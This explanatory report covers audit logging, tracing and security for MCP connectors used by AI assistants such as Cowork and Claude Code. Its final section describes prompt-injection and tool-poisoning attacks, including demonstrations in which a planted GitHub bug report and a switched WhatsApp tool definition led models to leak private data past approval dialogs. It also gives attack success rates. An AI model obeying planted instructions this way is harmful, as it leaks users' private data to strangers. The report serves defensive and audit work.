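Claude Code has separate settings and ignores the collector address entered for Cowork. If its traces are set to include tool output, they hold up to 60 kilobytes of a connector's result by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Code records this text only from successful calls, so the traces lack the output of failed calls, which an engineer would want to read.

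### How Cowork came into the record

Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as it stood on 27 March 2026, said that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. It told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Conversations were stored on employees' computers, and administrators couldn't export them. OpenTelemetry was already available, but Anthropic didn't consider it a replacement for audit logging.

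Anthropic later added Cowork and Claude Code to the Compliance API in beta. In *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, it told customers they could use their existing access keys and that transcripts would include calls to connectors. Anthropic now describes coverage of both products as stable. Coverage of Claude Science, the browser extension and the add-ins for Google's office applications remains in beta.

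Several kinds of session are still outside it:

- Claude Code sessions in which a developer signs in with an API key, or reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform.
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, including scheduled ones.
- Sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data.
- Local sessions in products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic keeps the transcripts it does capture for these organisations for 30 days at most.

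Two developers at the shop could therefore use the same program and connector, one signed in with a work account and the other with an API key, and the first would leave a full transcript while the second would leave none. An administrator who sees no transcript can't conclude that no session took place.

Even a complete transcript covers only what passed between the application and the model, so it omits anything that a local MCP server does but does not include in its reply. For local Cowork sessions, Anthropic suggests another source of information, a security sensor that an organisation can run inside the virtual machine where Claude's code executes. This feature is in beta.

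### What the support worker sees

The support worker has none of these tools. In Cowork, she mainly sees a call before it happens through an approval dialog. By default, Anthropic requires members to approve, in each new task, connector tools that can change data, and greys out the option "Allow for all tasks" until an administrator permits it. She would probably see a dialog before Claude created the ticket.

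She might not be asked to approve the email search, because tools labelled as read-only are exempt. Anthropic says most custom connectors don't label their tools, so their users have to approve harmless searches too. She can also switch to a mode called "Automatically approve", in which an automated check can decide whether to approve calls for her. Administrators can turn this mode off.

According to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*, answers from the Gmail connector cite each message they draw on, so afterwards she could follow a link to the complaint and compare it with Claude's account. To check the ticket, she would do best to open it in the tracker and read what was saved, including any address the model copied in.

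Her employer may be able to see more of her work than she realises. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* explains that the Primary Owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can request exports that may include members' conversations. Neither she nor the shop can similarly see when Anthropic's staff view their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log of each time the company's staff manually view a customer's content, but the log doesn't cover Claude's Enterprise seats or Cowork.

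### Who can see what

For a call from Cowork to a remote connector, the views compare like this:

| Party and source | That the call happened | Its arguments | Its result | The user's identity | The surrounding conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, in the assistant | Usually, from the dialog or the answer | If the assistant displays them | Through the answer | Her own | Yes |
| Administrator, audit-log export | No | No | No | For other events | No |
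| Administrator, Compliance API transcript | Yes | Yes, up to a size limit | Text only, up to a size limit | Yes | Yes, without the system prompt or tool definitions |
| Administrator, OpenTelemetry | Yes | Shortened, if switched on | Success and size only | Yes | Prompts and answers, if switched on |
| Assistant provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Claude account | Yes |
| Connector maker, dashboard | As part of a count | No | Error types only | As part of a count | No |
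| Connector maker, its own server | Yes | Yes | Yes | The account in its own service, if it requires sign-in | No |

The tracker company can see more than the dashboard shows, because its own server already receives the arguments and identifies the account that made the call. It can't see the conversation, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. The support worker's chat contains an email from a different company's service, written by a shopper who has no relationship with the tracker company. The support worker might also have asked about a colleague or her own health. The tracker company needs none of that to open a ticket, and if every connector maker received the whole conversation, switching on ten connectors would create ten more copies of it.

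But without the conversation, a connector maker can't see some of the most important failures. If the tracker also has a badly described tool for adding comments, Claude may add the complaint as a comment on an old ticket instead of opening a new one. The server carries out the call correctly, so its log and the dashboard both record a success. The tracker's engineers could recognise the mistake only if they knew what the support worker had typed. If Claude didn't call the tracker at all and told her to open the ticket herself, they would have no record.

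Connector makers can diagnose ordinary errors more easily if they keep good records of their own. Qlik, which makes data-analysis software, publishes an event each time a tool runs on its MCP server. The event includes the tool's name, how long it took, any error message and the client ID of the application that called it. If the tracker company did the same, it could pick out calls from Claude and compare the totals with Anthropic's figures, but it couldn't match individual calls because the dashboard has no identifiers for them.

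To investigate a single bad call, the tracker company has to ask its customer, the shop. The support worker could describe what she typed, or an administrator could send the relevant part of a transcript. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, so the administrator would first have to remove the shopper's details by hand.

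## What an audit needs, and where the records fall short

Eight months after the support worker opened the ticket, the shopper learns that outside contractors could read it, including her home address. The shop asks an auditor to find out how the address got into the ticket and who allowed it. The auditor was not involved in the events and can use only the records that the shop, the assistant provider and the tracker company kept.

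### Six questions about one ticket

| Question | What the record needs | Who could have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the ticket? | The user's message, her accounts in the assistant and the tracker, and the client ID and scopes of the token | The assistant provider (the message), the tracker company (the account) and the authorisation server (the permissions) |
| Which model and tool definition were in use? | The exact model version, the system prompt, and the definition of `create_ticket` that the client received | The assistant provider; the tracker company may have old definitions |
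| What did the client send? | The time, an identifier for the call and the complete arguments | The assistant provider, the tracker company, and the shop if it runs a gateway |
| What came back? | The complete result, including the ticket number and any error flag | The assistant provider, the tracker company, and the shop if it runs a gateway |
| Who approved the call? | The person or rule, the time, and the text on the approval screen | The assistant provider |
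| What changed in the tracker? | The saved ticket, every later edit, and every change to who could read it | The tracker company |

No single company can answer all six. The shop has to respond to the complaint, but it starts with almost none of these records unless it runs a gateway or exports transcripts.

The answer to the last question can change the verdict. Suppose the shop gave the contractors access to the billing team's queue in the fifth month. The tool call put the address in the ticket, but an administrator exposed it months later by granting that access. Even a perfect record of the call would not include the administrator's decision.

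The auditor needs more than the word "approved" to assess the approval. If the approval screen displayed only the first two lines of the description, the support worker could have agreed to the ticket without seeing the address. A standing rule may also have let the call through, in which case the auditor needs to know who set it.

The tool definition is the easiest item to lose. Anthropic's transcripts leave it out, and the tracker's current definition may differ from the one the model received eight months ago. An organization with a gateway could solve this with little effort by hashing each tool list that passes through and storing a full copy whenever the hash changes. Since July 2026, servers should identify themselves in every result, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, but the protocol's rules for tools warn that two servers can have the same name. The organization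 should therefore store the server's web address with each copy.

### The NSA's advice on logs, detection and inventory

In *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed MCP for organisations that use it in production or for high-stakes work. It concluded that the specification gives basic guidance on logging and leaves the rest to developers. It also concluded that many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data, but gave no figures. Majeed and colleagues found some logging in most of the public applications they studied, which suggests that sparse logs are a more common problem than missing ones.

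The NSA recommends logging every tool call and every call to a model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. It also recommends that the entries form a traceable sequence and include source information from web headers where available. An auditor could use such a log to see whose account made the call and what the client sent. The hash would help only if someone had also saved the tracker's reply.

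The logging advice doesn't mention tool definitions or approvals. Elsewhere, the NSA criticises approval workflows because some implementations provide no way to codify approvals. It adds that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities without anyone approving the change.

The NSA recommends sending the records to systems that security teams already use, such as a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many sources and raises alerts. The logs should let security teams detect repeated or malformed requests, authorisation failures and attempts to exceed a role's permissions. Developers should also help the security team recognise suspicious patterns, such as unexpected tool calls, without raising too many false alarms. In the shop, a support account that suddenly began exporting customer records would be worth an alert.

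When one tool's output feeds another, the NSA recommends logging and inspecting each output before passing it on. It warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and immature, so the shop shouldn't rely on a proxy alone to decide whether an email is harmless.

An organisation should also keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool it has deployed, with versions, patch history and known security concerns, so that it can react quickly when someone discloses a flaw. The NSA adds that organisations should regularly scan their networks for servers that require no sign-in, have known flaws, run without approval or have uncontrolled internet access. Servers can change ports, so comparing each scan with the previous one helps find new or altered servers.

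A scan of the shop's network would miss both of its connectors, because the email company and the tracker company run them elsewhere. It would also miss a local server that communicates only through standard input and output, which opens no network port. Scans are most useful for finding servers that an organisation's own developers have set up and forgotten.

The NSA prefers local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. If "local" means an employee's laptop, central logging becomes harder. A server on the organisation's own infrastructure avoids the conflict.

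The NSA's guidance cites the November 2025 specification, which predates the July revision, so parts of it need updating. It recommends that logs follow actions "across sessions", but the current protocol has no sessions, so developers need to use a trace or conversation identifier instead. A scanner that recognises servers by the old handshake may miss those that support only the new version, unless it also sends a `server/discover` request. The revision makes some of the recommended logging easier, because tool names now appear in web headers and trace identifiers have standard fields.

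The NSA's main criticism still applies because the July specification doesn't list any fields for a log. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, September 2026) credits the July release with better access control but argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. That criticism is fair on logging but a little harsh on tracing, which now has standard fields.

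### OWASP's logging category

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks "Lack of Audit and Telemetry" eighth in its top ten for MCP. Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends about its own operation. The list is a beta version, in the third of five planned phases, and includes no incident counts to support its order. This entry would be hard to rank in any case, because missing logs don't let an attacker in but do make the other nine risks harder to detect and investigate.

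OWASP's *MCP08:2025* lists seven essential fields: the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, a summary of the response and, "if applicable", the user's identity. The user's identity matters most when staff share a service account. The list omits the approval, the model version and what changed in the tracker. OWASP separately tells developers to log schema versions and snapshots of the context, which could help an auditor recover the tool definition.

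OWASP's warning signs include a lack of log entries while people are using the system and a sudden drop in incoming records. A changed setting, a broken connection or an attacker could cause either. A dashboard that counts only errors would miss both, so the shop should also set an alert for missing records.

OWASP recommends practice audits, in which investigators try to reconstruct events from the logs, and tests in which someone tampers with a log to see whether an alert goes off. The shop could pick an ordinary ticket from last month and ask an uninvolved colleague to answer the six questions. If nobody has switched on transcripts, the shop would find out in time to start collecting them before a dispute.

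The page is visibly unfinished, and its reading list contains only the placeholder "abc". Its attack scenarios, such as a healthcare agent that exports patient data for months, are illustrations without named cases.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

The tracker company has a stake in the auditor's findings, and it also controls the log of what happened to the ticket. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry's text and on the previous entry's hash:

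```text
hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n-1, text of entry n)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A small change in the text gives a very different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the tracker's log might look like this:

```text
No.  Entry                                              Previous  Hash
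1    10:42  Support worker's account creates T-4182     0000      7c1e
2    10:57  Billing team opens T-4182                   7c1e      b09a
3    11:20  Billing team closes T-4182                  b09a      42f3
```

Suppose someone later edits entry 1 to name a different account. The entry's hash might become `e5d4`, but entry 2 still contains `7c1e`, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

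Someone with full control of the log could also recompute entry 2 and every entry after it. A chain that only the tracker company holds therefore proves little to anyone else. The company can fix this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider. If it sent `42f3` to the shop that evening, the shop could detect later changes to those entries because the final hash would no longer match its copy. The shop could also tell if any had been removed from the end of the log, which checking the remaining chain would not reveal.

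OWASP recommends protecting log files with SHA-256 or HMAC, a method that combines a hash with a secret key. It also recommends append-only or write-once storage and a rule that two people must authorise any deletion. Microsoft's *MCP08*, a guide to meeting this OWASP category on Microsoft's cloud, recommends similar storage and the same rule. These controls can stop an intruder or one dishonest employee, but they protect less against the company itself if it holds the key and administers the storage.

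Even with outside copies, a chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the company handed over the hash, not that they were true or complete when the server wrote them. If the server mixed up two employees' authorisations and recorded the wrong name, the chain preserves the wrong name. If the server also copied the complaint elsewhere and wrote no entry about it, the chain shows no gap.

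*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works relevant to tracing AI agents, distinguishes how a record came about ("provenance origin") from how it is protected against modification ("trace assurance"). The survey found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in those works.

The NSA suggests adding cryptographic signatures to sensitive MCP messages, along with expiry times and protection against replayed messages. If the tracker company signed its replies with a key only it held, it would have trouble later denying that it sent a reply the shop had kept. The specification doesn't provide for such signatures, so both sides would have to agree on an extension. A server could still sign a false reply, so the auditor also needs the assistant provider's records for comparison.

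### What influenced the call

With complete and accurate logs, the auditor can list the calls: an email search, then a new ticket with the address in its description. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it.

The log can show that the model received the email before it wrote the ticket but, like a trace, it can't show why the model included the address. Justifying the ticket's contents is a separate matter. The email is good evidence that the shopper complained about a double charge, but the shop would need its payment records to confirm that she was charged twice. If the billing team refunded her because of the ticket alone, the ticket would have influenced the decision without justifying it.

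Wang and colleagues represent an agent's run as a graph. Its nodes are pieces of information, such as the email, and steps, such as the search. Nine types of link connect them, so an investigator can tell a source that supports a claim from a step that caused an action. To examine only the evidence, the investigator can leave out the links that show causes and the order of steps. Different runs can look identical without those links, so this view can't replace the log of calls.

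The graph can include a "candidate" link when content appears to have passed from a source into a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports it. The shopper's address, which appears in the email and then in the ticket, is a similar case.

The auditor can report that match as fact, but any explanation of why the model copied the address is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The model's own explanation wouldn't settle the question, because it may not describe what influenced the call.

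A vendor that promises to show why an agent acted would have trouble using existing tests to prove that it can. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogue in their survey evaluates the complete chain of provenance. However, the researchers found their sources by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed relevant tests and commercial products.

### Knowing which connectors exist

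The auditor can request records only from systems that someone knows about. If a colleague connected a second tracker without telling anyone, the shop's log could be complete for the first tracker and empty for the second. The shop might then conclude that nobody used a second tracker.

Trent (2026), in *Going Deeper*, relayed a reader's example from their organisation's tenant (its own area of Microsoft's cloud). The administrators' page for Copilot connectors showed 122 MCP connections, but Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI and the applications page in Defender, Microsoft's security product, each showed only 5 MCP servers.

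Trent explains that the pages count different things. The Copilot page lists connectors that are available or switched on, including some that Microsoft enables by default, even if hardly anyone uses them. The two security pages list servers that Defender has detected and classified. Both numbers could therefore be correct, but neither is a total for the organisation.

These figures come from one reader, and Trent doesn't compare the two lists entry by entry, so it's unclear how much they overlap. His explanation is still plausible, so administrators can't assume that a low count means low risk, since Defender may have detected only five servers because it can't see the others.

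Microsoft's other sources have gaps too. A preview of its network logging identifies remote MCP traffic by its protocol, so it can find servers that aren't in any catalogue. It generally needs software on each device and the ability to inspect encrypted traffic. It also misses local servers that communicate through standard input and output. Defender can find some of these local servers by reading the settings of supported AI applications on employees' computers.

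Trent recommends combining all these lists and removing duplicates. An organisation can identify a remote server by its web address, and a local one by the command that starts it and its package or file path. For each server, he would record:

- how it connects and how users sign in
- which source revealed it
- which tools it offers, where the organisation can see them
- which applications, people and devices use it
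- who owns it and whether the organisation approved it

An auditor also needs to know when each connector was added or removed. Today's inventory won't show which connectors the support worker had active eight months ago, so the shop should keep old versions of it or log each change.

Unapproved servers are ninth on the OWASP list, under the name "Shadow MCP Servers". Developers and researchers often set them up for experiments or convenience, frequently with default passwords or loose permissions. Making servers quick to register may bring more of them into the inventory than banning unapproved ones, because a ban gives people a reason to hide them.

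### Keeping evidence without keeping every secret

A log with complete arguments and results could contain the shopper's email, her address and any password someone pasted into a chat. The first entry in OWASP's MCP list warns that secrets in protocol logs can give attackers access to other systems. The list's logging entry also warns against suppressing logs too broadly because of privacy concerns, and recommends redacting sensitive fields instead.

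The NSA and Microsoft differ on how much to keep. The NSA wants the exact parameters of every call. Microsoft recommends that, by default, organisations record redacted summaries, tool names, authorisation decisions and linking identifiers instead of raw content that contains secrets. For the disputed ticket, Microsoft's approach could show when the call happened and which tool ran, but it would show that the description contained an address only if the summary noted it. The NSA's approach would show exactly what the client sent, but it would also create another copy of the shopper's address.

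The shop can treat fields differently. Passwords and access tokens are dangerous to keep and rarely needed as evidence, so they should stay out of the log. Arguments and results can be important evidence, but few people need to read them. The shop could encrypt them in a separate store for a short time, and keep for longer an index with the time, account, tool, approval, types of personal data and a hash of each text.

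OWASP also recommends masking users' identities and restricting who can read the logs, with separate access for routine monitoring and security investigations. An audit log must show who acted, so someone must be able to reverse the masking.

Separating the text from the index also helps with deletion. If a hash chain includes only a hash of the shopper's complaint, the shop can delete the complaint and still verify the chain, whereas nobody could fully verify a chain that included the deleted text itself. Someone could guess a short text, such as an address, and check the guess against the hash, so the shop should add a random value to short texts before hashing and delete that value along with the text.

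### Legal duties and when they apply

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end times of each use and the people who verified the results.

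Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, but only for logs "under their control". Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

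The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI connected with products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amended article doesn't mention connectors, so it is unclear whether adding one could count as a significant change.

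Using MCP doesn't by itself make an AI system high-risk, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The furniture shop's use of an assistant to open billing tickets would not normally qualify. Annex III includes recruitment, so an assistant that read job applications through a connector and ranked the candidates would probably be high-risk. The shop would then have to retain the logs it controls, monitor the system and inform the applicants.

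Those logs would probably include any from the shop's own gateway and any transcripts the shop had exported, but not records that only the recruitment service held. The shop could therefore meet its retention duty and still be unable to show what the assistant had changed in that service. It would need an agreement with the connector maker to get that evidence.

Technical standards may eventually make the logging requirement more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The others were still in development.

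Other rules may already apply to the shop. If a connector handles customers' card details, the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, could matter. OWASP gives one year as that standard's minimum log retention period. OWASP also lists the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among frameworks that require activity and access logs. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data and show that they comply, but it doesn't specify which fields logs must contain. It also limits how long they may keep personal data, including in logs.

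A six-month retention period would have been too short for the shopper, who complained after eight months. The shop should choose a period based on when disputes usually arise and which laws apply, and document its reasons. Once it receives a complaint, it should pause routine deletion of the relevant records and ask the assistant provider and the tracker company to do the same.

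## Instructions planted in tool descriptions and tool results

Anyone can email the furniture shop, so the complaint that the support worker's assistant read could also have contained an instruction for the assistant, such as a request to put extra information in the ticket. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. If the model followed the instruction, it would be using the support worker's permissions on behalf of a stranger.

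### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. If a complaint contains the words "delete everything", the tracker's database stores the words without acting on them, because the program passes them as a value. A language model has no such barrier. The host puts the system prompt, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results into one context, and the model works out its next step from all of it. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than the words in an email, but this learned behavior sometimes fails.

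MCP doesn't supply the missing barrier. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, point out that a model chooses tools by reading free-text descriptions that the protocol does not check. Outside text can reach the model in three ways:

- **Tool definitions.** The description of a tool, and of each field in its input format, enters the context before the model starts on the user's task. Planting instructions here is called tool poisoning, and the model doesn't have to call the poisoned tool to be affected by it.
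- **Tool results.** The server writes these, including its error messages.
- **Documents that a tool fetches.** An email, a web page or a bug report arrives inside a tool result, but someone else wrote it.

A malicious server can plant hostile text in its own tool definitions and results, but an honest server can also deliver such text without its maker knowing, because it passes on what other people have written. The shop can protect itself from a malicious server by checking who made it and refusing to connect it. This doesn't help with the email connector, which has to return strangers' emails to be useful.

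Hostile text can also arrive in places that few people would think to check. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) gives the titles of proposed code changes and the biographies on user profiles as examples, since other GitHub users can edit both. The study tested whether software could find such openings from tool descriptions, without seeing any code. Of 95 tools with confirmed weaknesses, its method identified 94 and a general AI agent identified 81. The researchers counted a tool as weak if it could pass an outsider's text to a model, whether or not any model would obey that text, so a tool can count as weak even when it works as its maker intended.

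### Three harmless abilities that are dangerous together

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the developer Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. When all three are present, an attacker can plant text that makes the model fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one prevents that kind of leak, but a planted instruction could still do other damage, such as closing every open ticket.

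Together, the shop's two connectors have all three. The mailbox contains private messages and emails from strangers, and data can leave through a ticket that outside contractors can read. Neither connector maker can fix this, because neither knows what the other's connector can do. An email connector that can also send mail has all three by itself.

### The GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI agents, showed how this could happen on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public project and several private ones. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone may post a bug report on a public project, so they posted one containing planted instructions. The user then asked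 Claude to look at the project's open bug reports.

Claude read the planted report, opened the private projects and put what it found into a proposed code change on the public project, where anyone could read it. The leak included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have prevented the leak. But Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

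The NSA later cited this case and blamed the server's blanket access to a user's public and private projects. That diagnosis is right, but the NSA wrongly says that "malicious or compromised tools" read the private content. The tools in the demonstration were trustworthy, and only the bug report was malicious. Vetting the server would therefore not have prevented the leak, but a token limited to the public project would have.

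The WhatsApp demonstrations came a month earlier. In the first, described in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers connected an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a harmless tool. After the user approved the tool, the researchers' server replaced its description with instructions about how to handle WhatsApp messages. The next time the model sent a message, it followed those instructions and sent the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp, without ever calling the malicious tool.

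The user saw an approval dialog for the message. It showed a bare phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen history was in the same message, outside the visible part of the dialog.

Two days later the researchers added a second test that didn't need a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the model leaked the user's contacts after reading it. They found this slightly harder than planting text in a tool definition, and suggested that training may have taught models to trust tool results less than tool definitions.

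A company that sells protection against such attacks staged both demonstrations. They show that the attacks worked on products people were using in spring 2025, but they are not evidence that criminals were doing the same.

### Definitions that change after approval

Security researchers call the switch in the first WhatsApp test a rug pull. It works because people approve a tool once, but its server can send a new definition whenever a client asks for the tool list. Some clients at the time showed users the original description but didn't tell them when it changed. The protocol's change notifications don't prevent this, because a malicious server can omit them.

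For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) inspected the code of eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents). None compared a new tool list with the previous one or checked tool descriptions for planted instructions.

The two researchers sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the host should protect against changed definitions by reviewing tool calls. The developers of LangChain, a widely used framework, said their library was meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplied it. Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, which its documentation describes as trusted.

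Each reply is defensible when one piece of software is considered alone. A library can't know which servers its users trust, and a notice sent by an attacker is worthless. But reviewing calls is a weak safeguard when the call looks normal, as the WhatsApp message did. The replies also leave the customer organisation to find out whether anyone checks the tool definitions.

### How often the attacks work on recent models

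In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli also ran one of the largest tests of poisoned tools, trying 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks plus a bare connection to the model). In each run, the model received a harmless request and had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. They also ran a web server that stood in for the attacker's server and recorded whatever it received.

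The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. The success rate varied far more by model than by framework. It ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Success usually meant the model had made a call aimed at the attacker or read the secret file. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker in only 12.1% of the successful runs, partly because many calls went to dummy tools that didn't transmit anything.

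*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It tested nine models in the same surrounding agent, running 125 scenarios three times on each. The attacks succeeded in 64.4% of trials on average, and in 44.3% against even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark it had developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen.

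| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic and Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 0.5% on one attempt, 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Shaikh and Montaruli, 465 runs, no added defences | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, 530 runs | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same, 354 runs | 12.4% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | The same, 493 runs | 49.7% |
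| Claude Opus 4.7 | Birhan and colleagues, 375 trials, no scanning | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | The same | 81.6% |

GPT-5.5 has two reported attack success rates, 12.4% and 67.5%, probably mainly because the two teams counted different things. Shaikh and Montaruli looked for attempts to steal data. Birhan and colleagues included 25 types of attack, and for some of them success meant only that the model accepted manipulated content. Their total also includes attacks on the network connection, which the model never sees and can't resist. GPT-5.5's rate was still 61.8% for attacks through servers and tools alone. None of these figures is the chance that a company using GPT-5.5 will suffer an attack.

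Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted text in agents' tasks, reports attack success rates of 26.3% against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Scoring the outcomes with a language model gave an average success rate of 19.6% across all models, while a simpler rule gave 15.4%.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another Gray Swan test, which replays 85 recorded agent runs and inserts hostile text partway through. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so other companies' models may look more resistant than they are.

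Attacks on the best models now rarely work in these tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Attackers can also try many times. If the rate of 0.2% held in practice, someone who sent one hostile email to each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about two. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

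None of these rates covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

People still often cite an older figure, that an assistant with five connected servers has a 78.3% chance of compromise. It comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which gave an attacker control of one of the five servers. With a single server, also under the attacker's control, the rate was 47.8%. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. The 78.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of the risk from five honest connectors on a current model, although a hostile server can plausibly do more harm when the model can use more tools. The same caution applies to the 72.8% reported by MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, which was the highest rate for any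 agent it tested.

### What the defences gain and cost

**Pinning** means storing a fingerprint of each tool definition when someone approves it and stopping if the definition later changes. It would have caught the switch in the first WhatsApp test. It doesn't protect against definitions that were hostile from the start or against hostile tool results, so it would not have helped in the GitHub case. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning but leave measuring it to future work. But honest connector makers also change their definitions, so someone has to read each new version. An administrator could do this once for the whole organisation at a gateway, which would have to allow for servers that show different tools to different users.

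**Content filters** look for planted instructions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that checked tool descriptions for command-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as telling the model to use it instead. The filter read only descriptions, so it could not catch instructions that arrived in a tool result.

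Birhan and colleagues had a second model check the user's request, the tool definitions and the results. In a smaller study of eight attack types on four models, this cut successful attacks by 48.8% compared with no defence, so about half of the attacks that succeeded without the checker still succeeded with it. The checker read each result only after the tool had run, and could not undo what the tool had done. It read tool definitions only at registration, so it would have missed later changes, and it let everything through when it stopped working.

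Anthropic's own safeguards have done better in browsers, though the models tested are no longer current. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, lists an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 55.41% to 4.05%.

A filter can also check outgoing data. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its remote server would scan the inputs of tool calls to public repositories and block those containing exposed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Most users can override the block. The scan would probably not have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary isn't a credential.

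**Separating data from instructions** is the most direct remedy and the hardest to enforce. When Maloyan and Namiot instructed the model in its system prompt not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, cross-server attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%. Shaikh and Montaruli want MCP to add a label that distinguishes descriptive text from instructions. But a malicious server would write its own labels, so the host would need a rule for which servers' labels to trust.

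**Restricting data flows** doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Invariant Labs suggested a rule that an agent may touch only one GitHub repository per session, which would have blocked the leak. It would also block a developer whose task really does involve two repositories. Maloyan and Namiot measured this trade-off for transfers between servers:

| Rule for moving data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
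|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The strictest rule would make the furniture shop's task impossible, because copying a complaint from an email into a ticket is a transfer between servers.

These results also cast doubt on the benefit the two researchers report for AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol, which adds signed messages, certificates stating what a server may do, and limits on transfers. They report that it cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message. By default it asks the user to approve transfers, and they cite the 87.4% completion rate as evidence that it remains usable. But their success rate for attacks between servers under AttestMCP is 8.7%, the same as under the rule that forbids transfers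 altogether. An organisation should not expect to get both the lower attack rate and the higher completion rate. Signatures also don't help when an authorised server returns hostile content.

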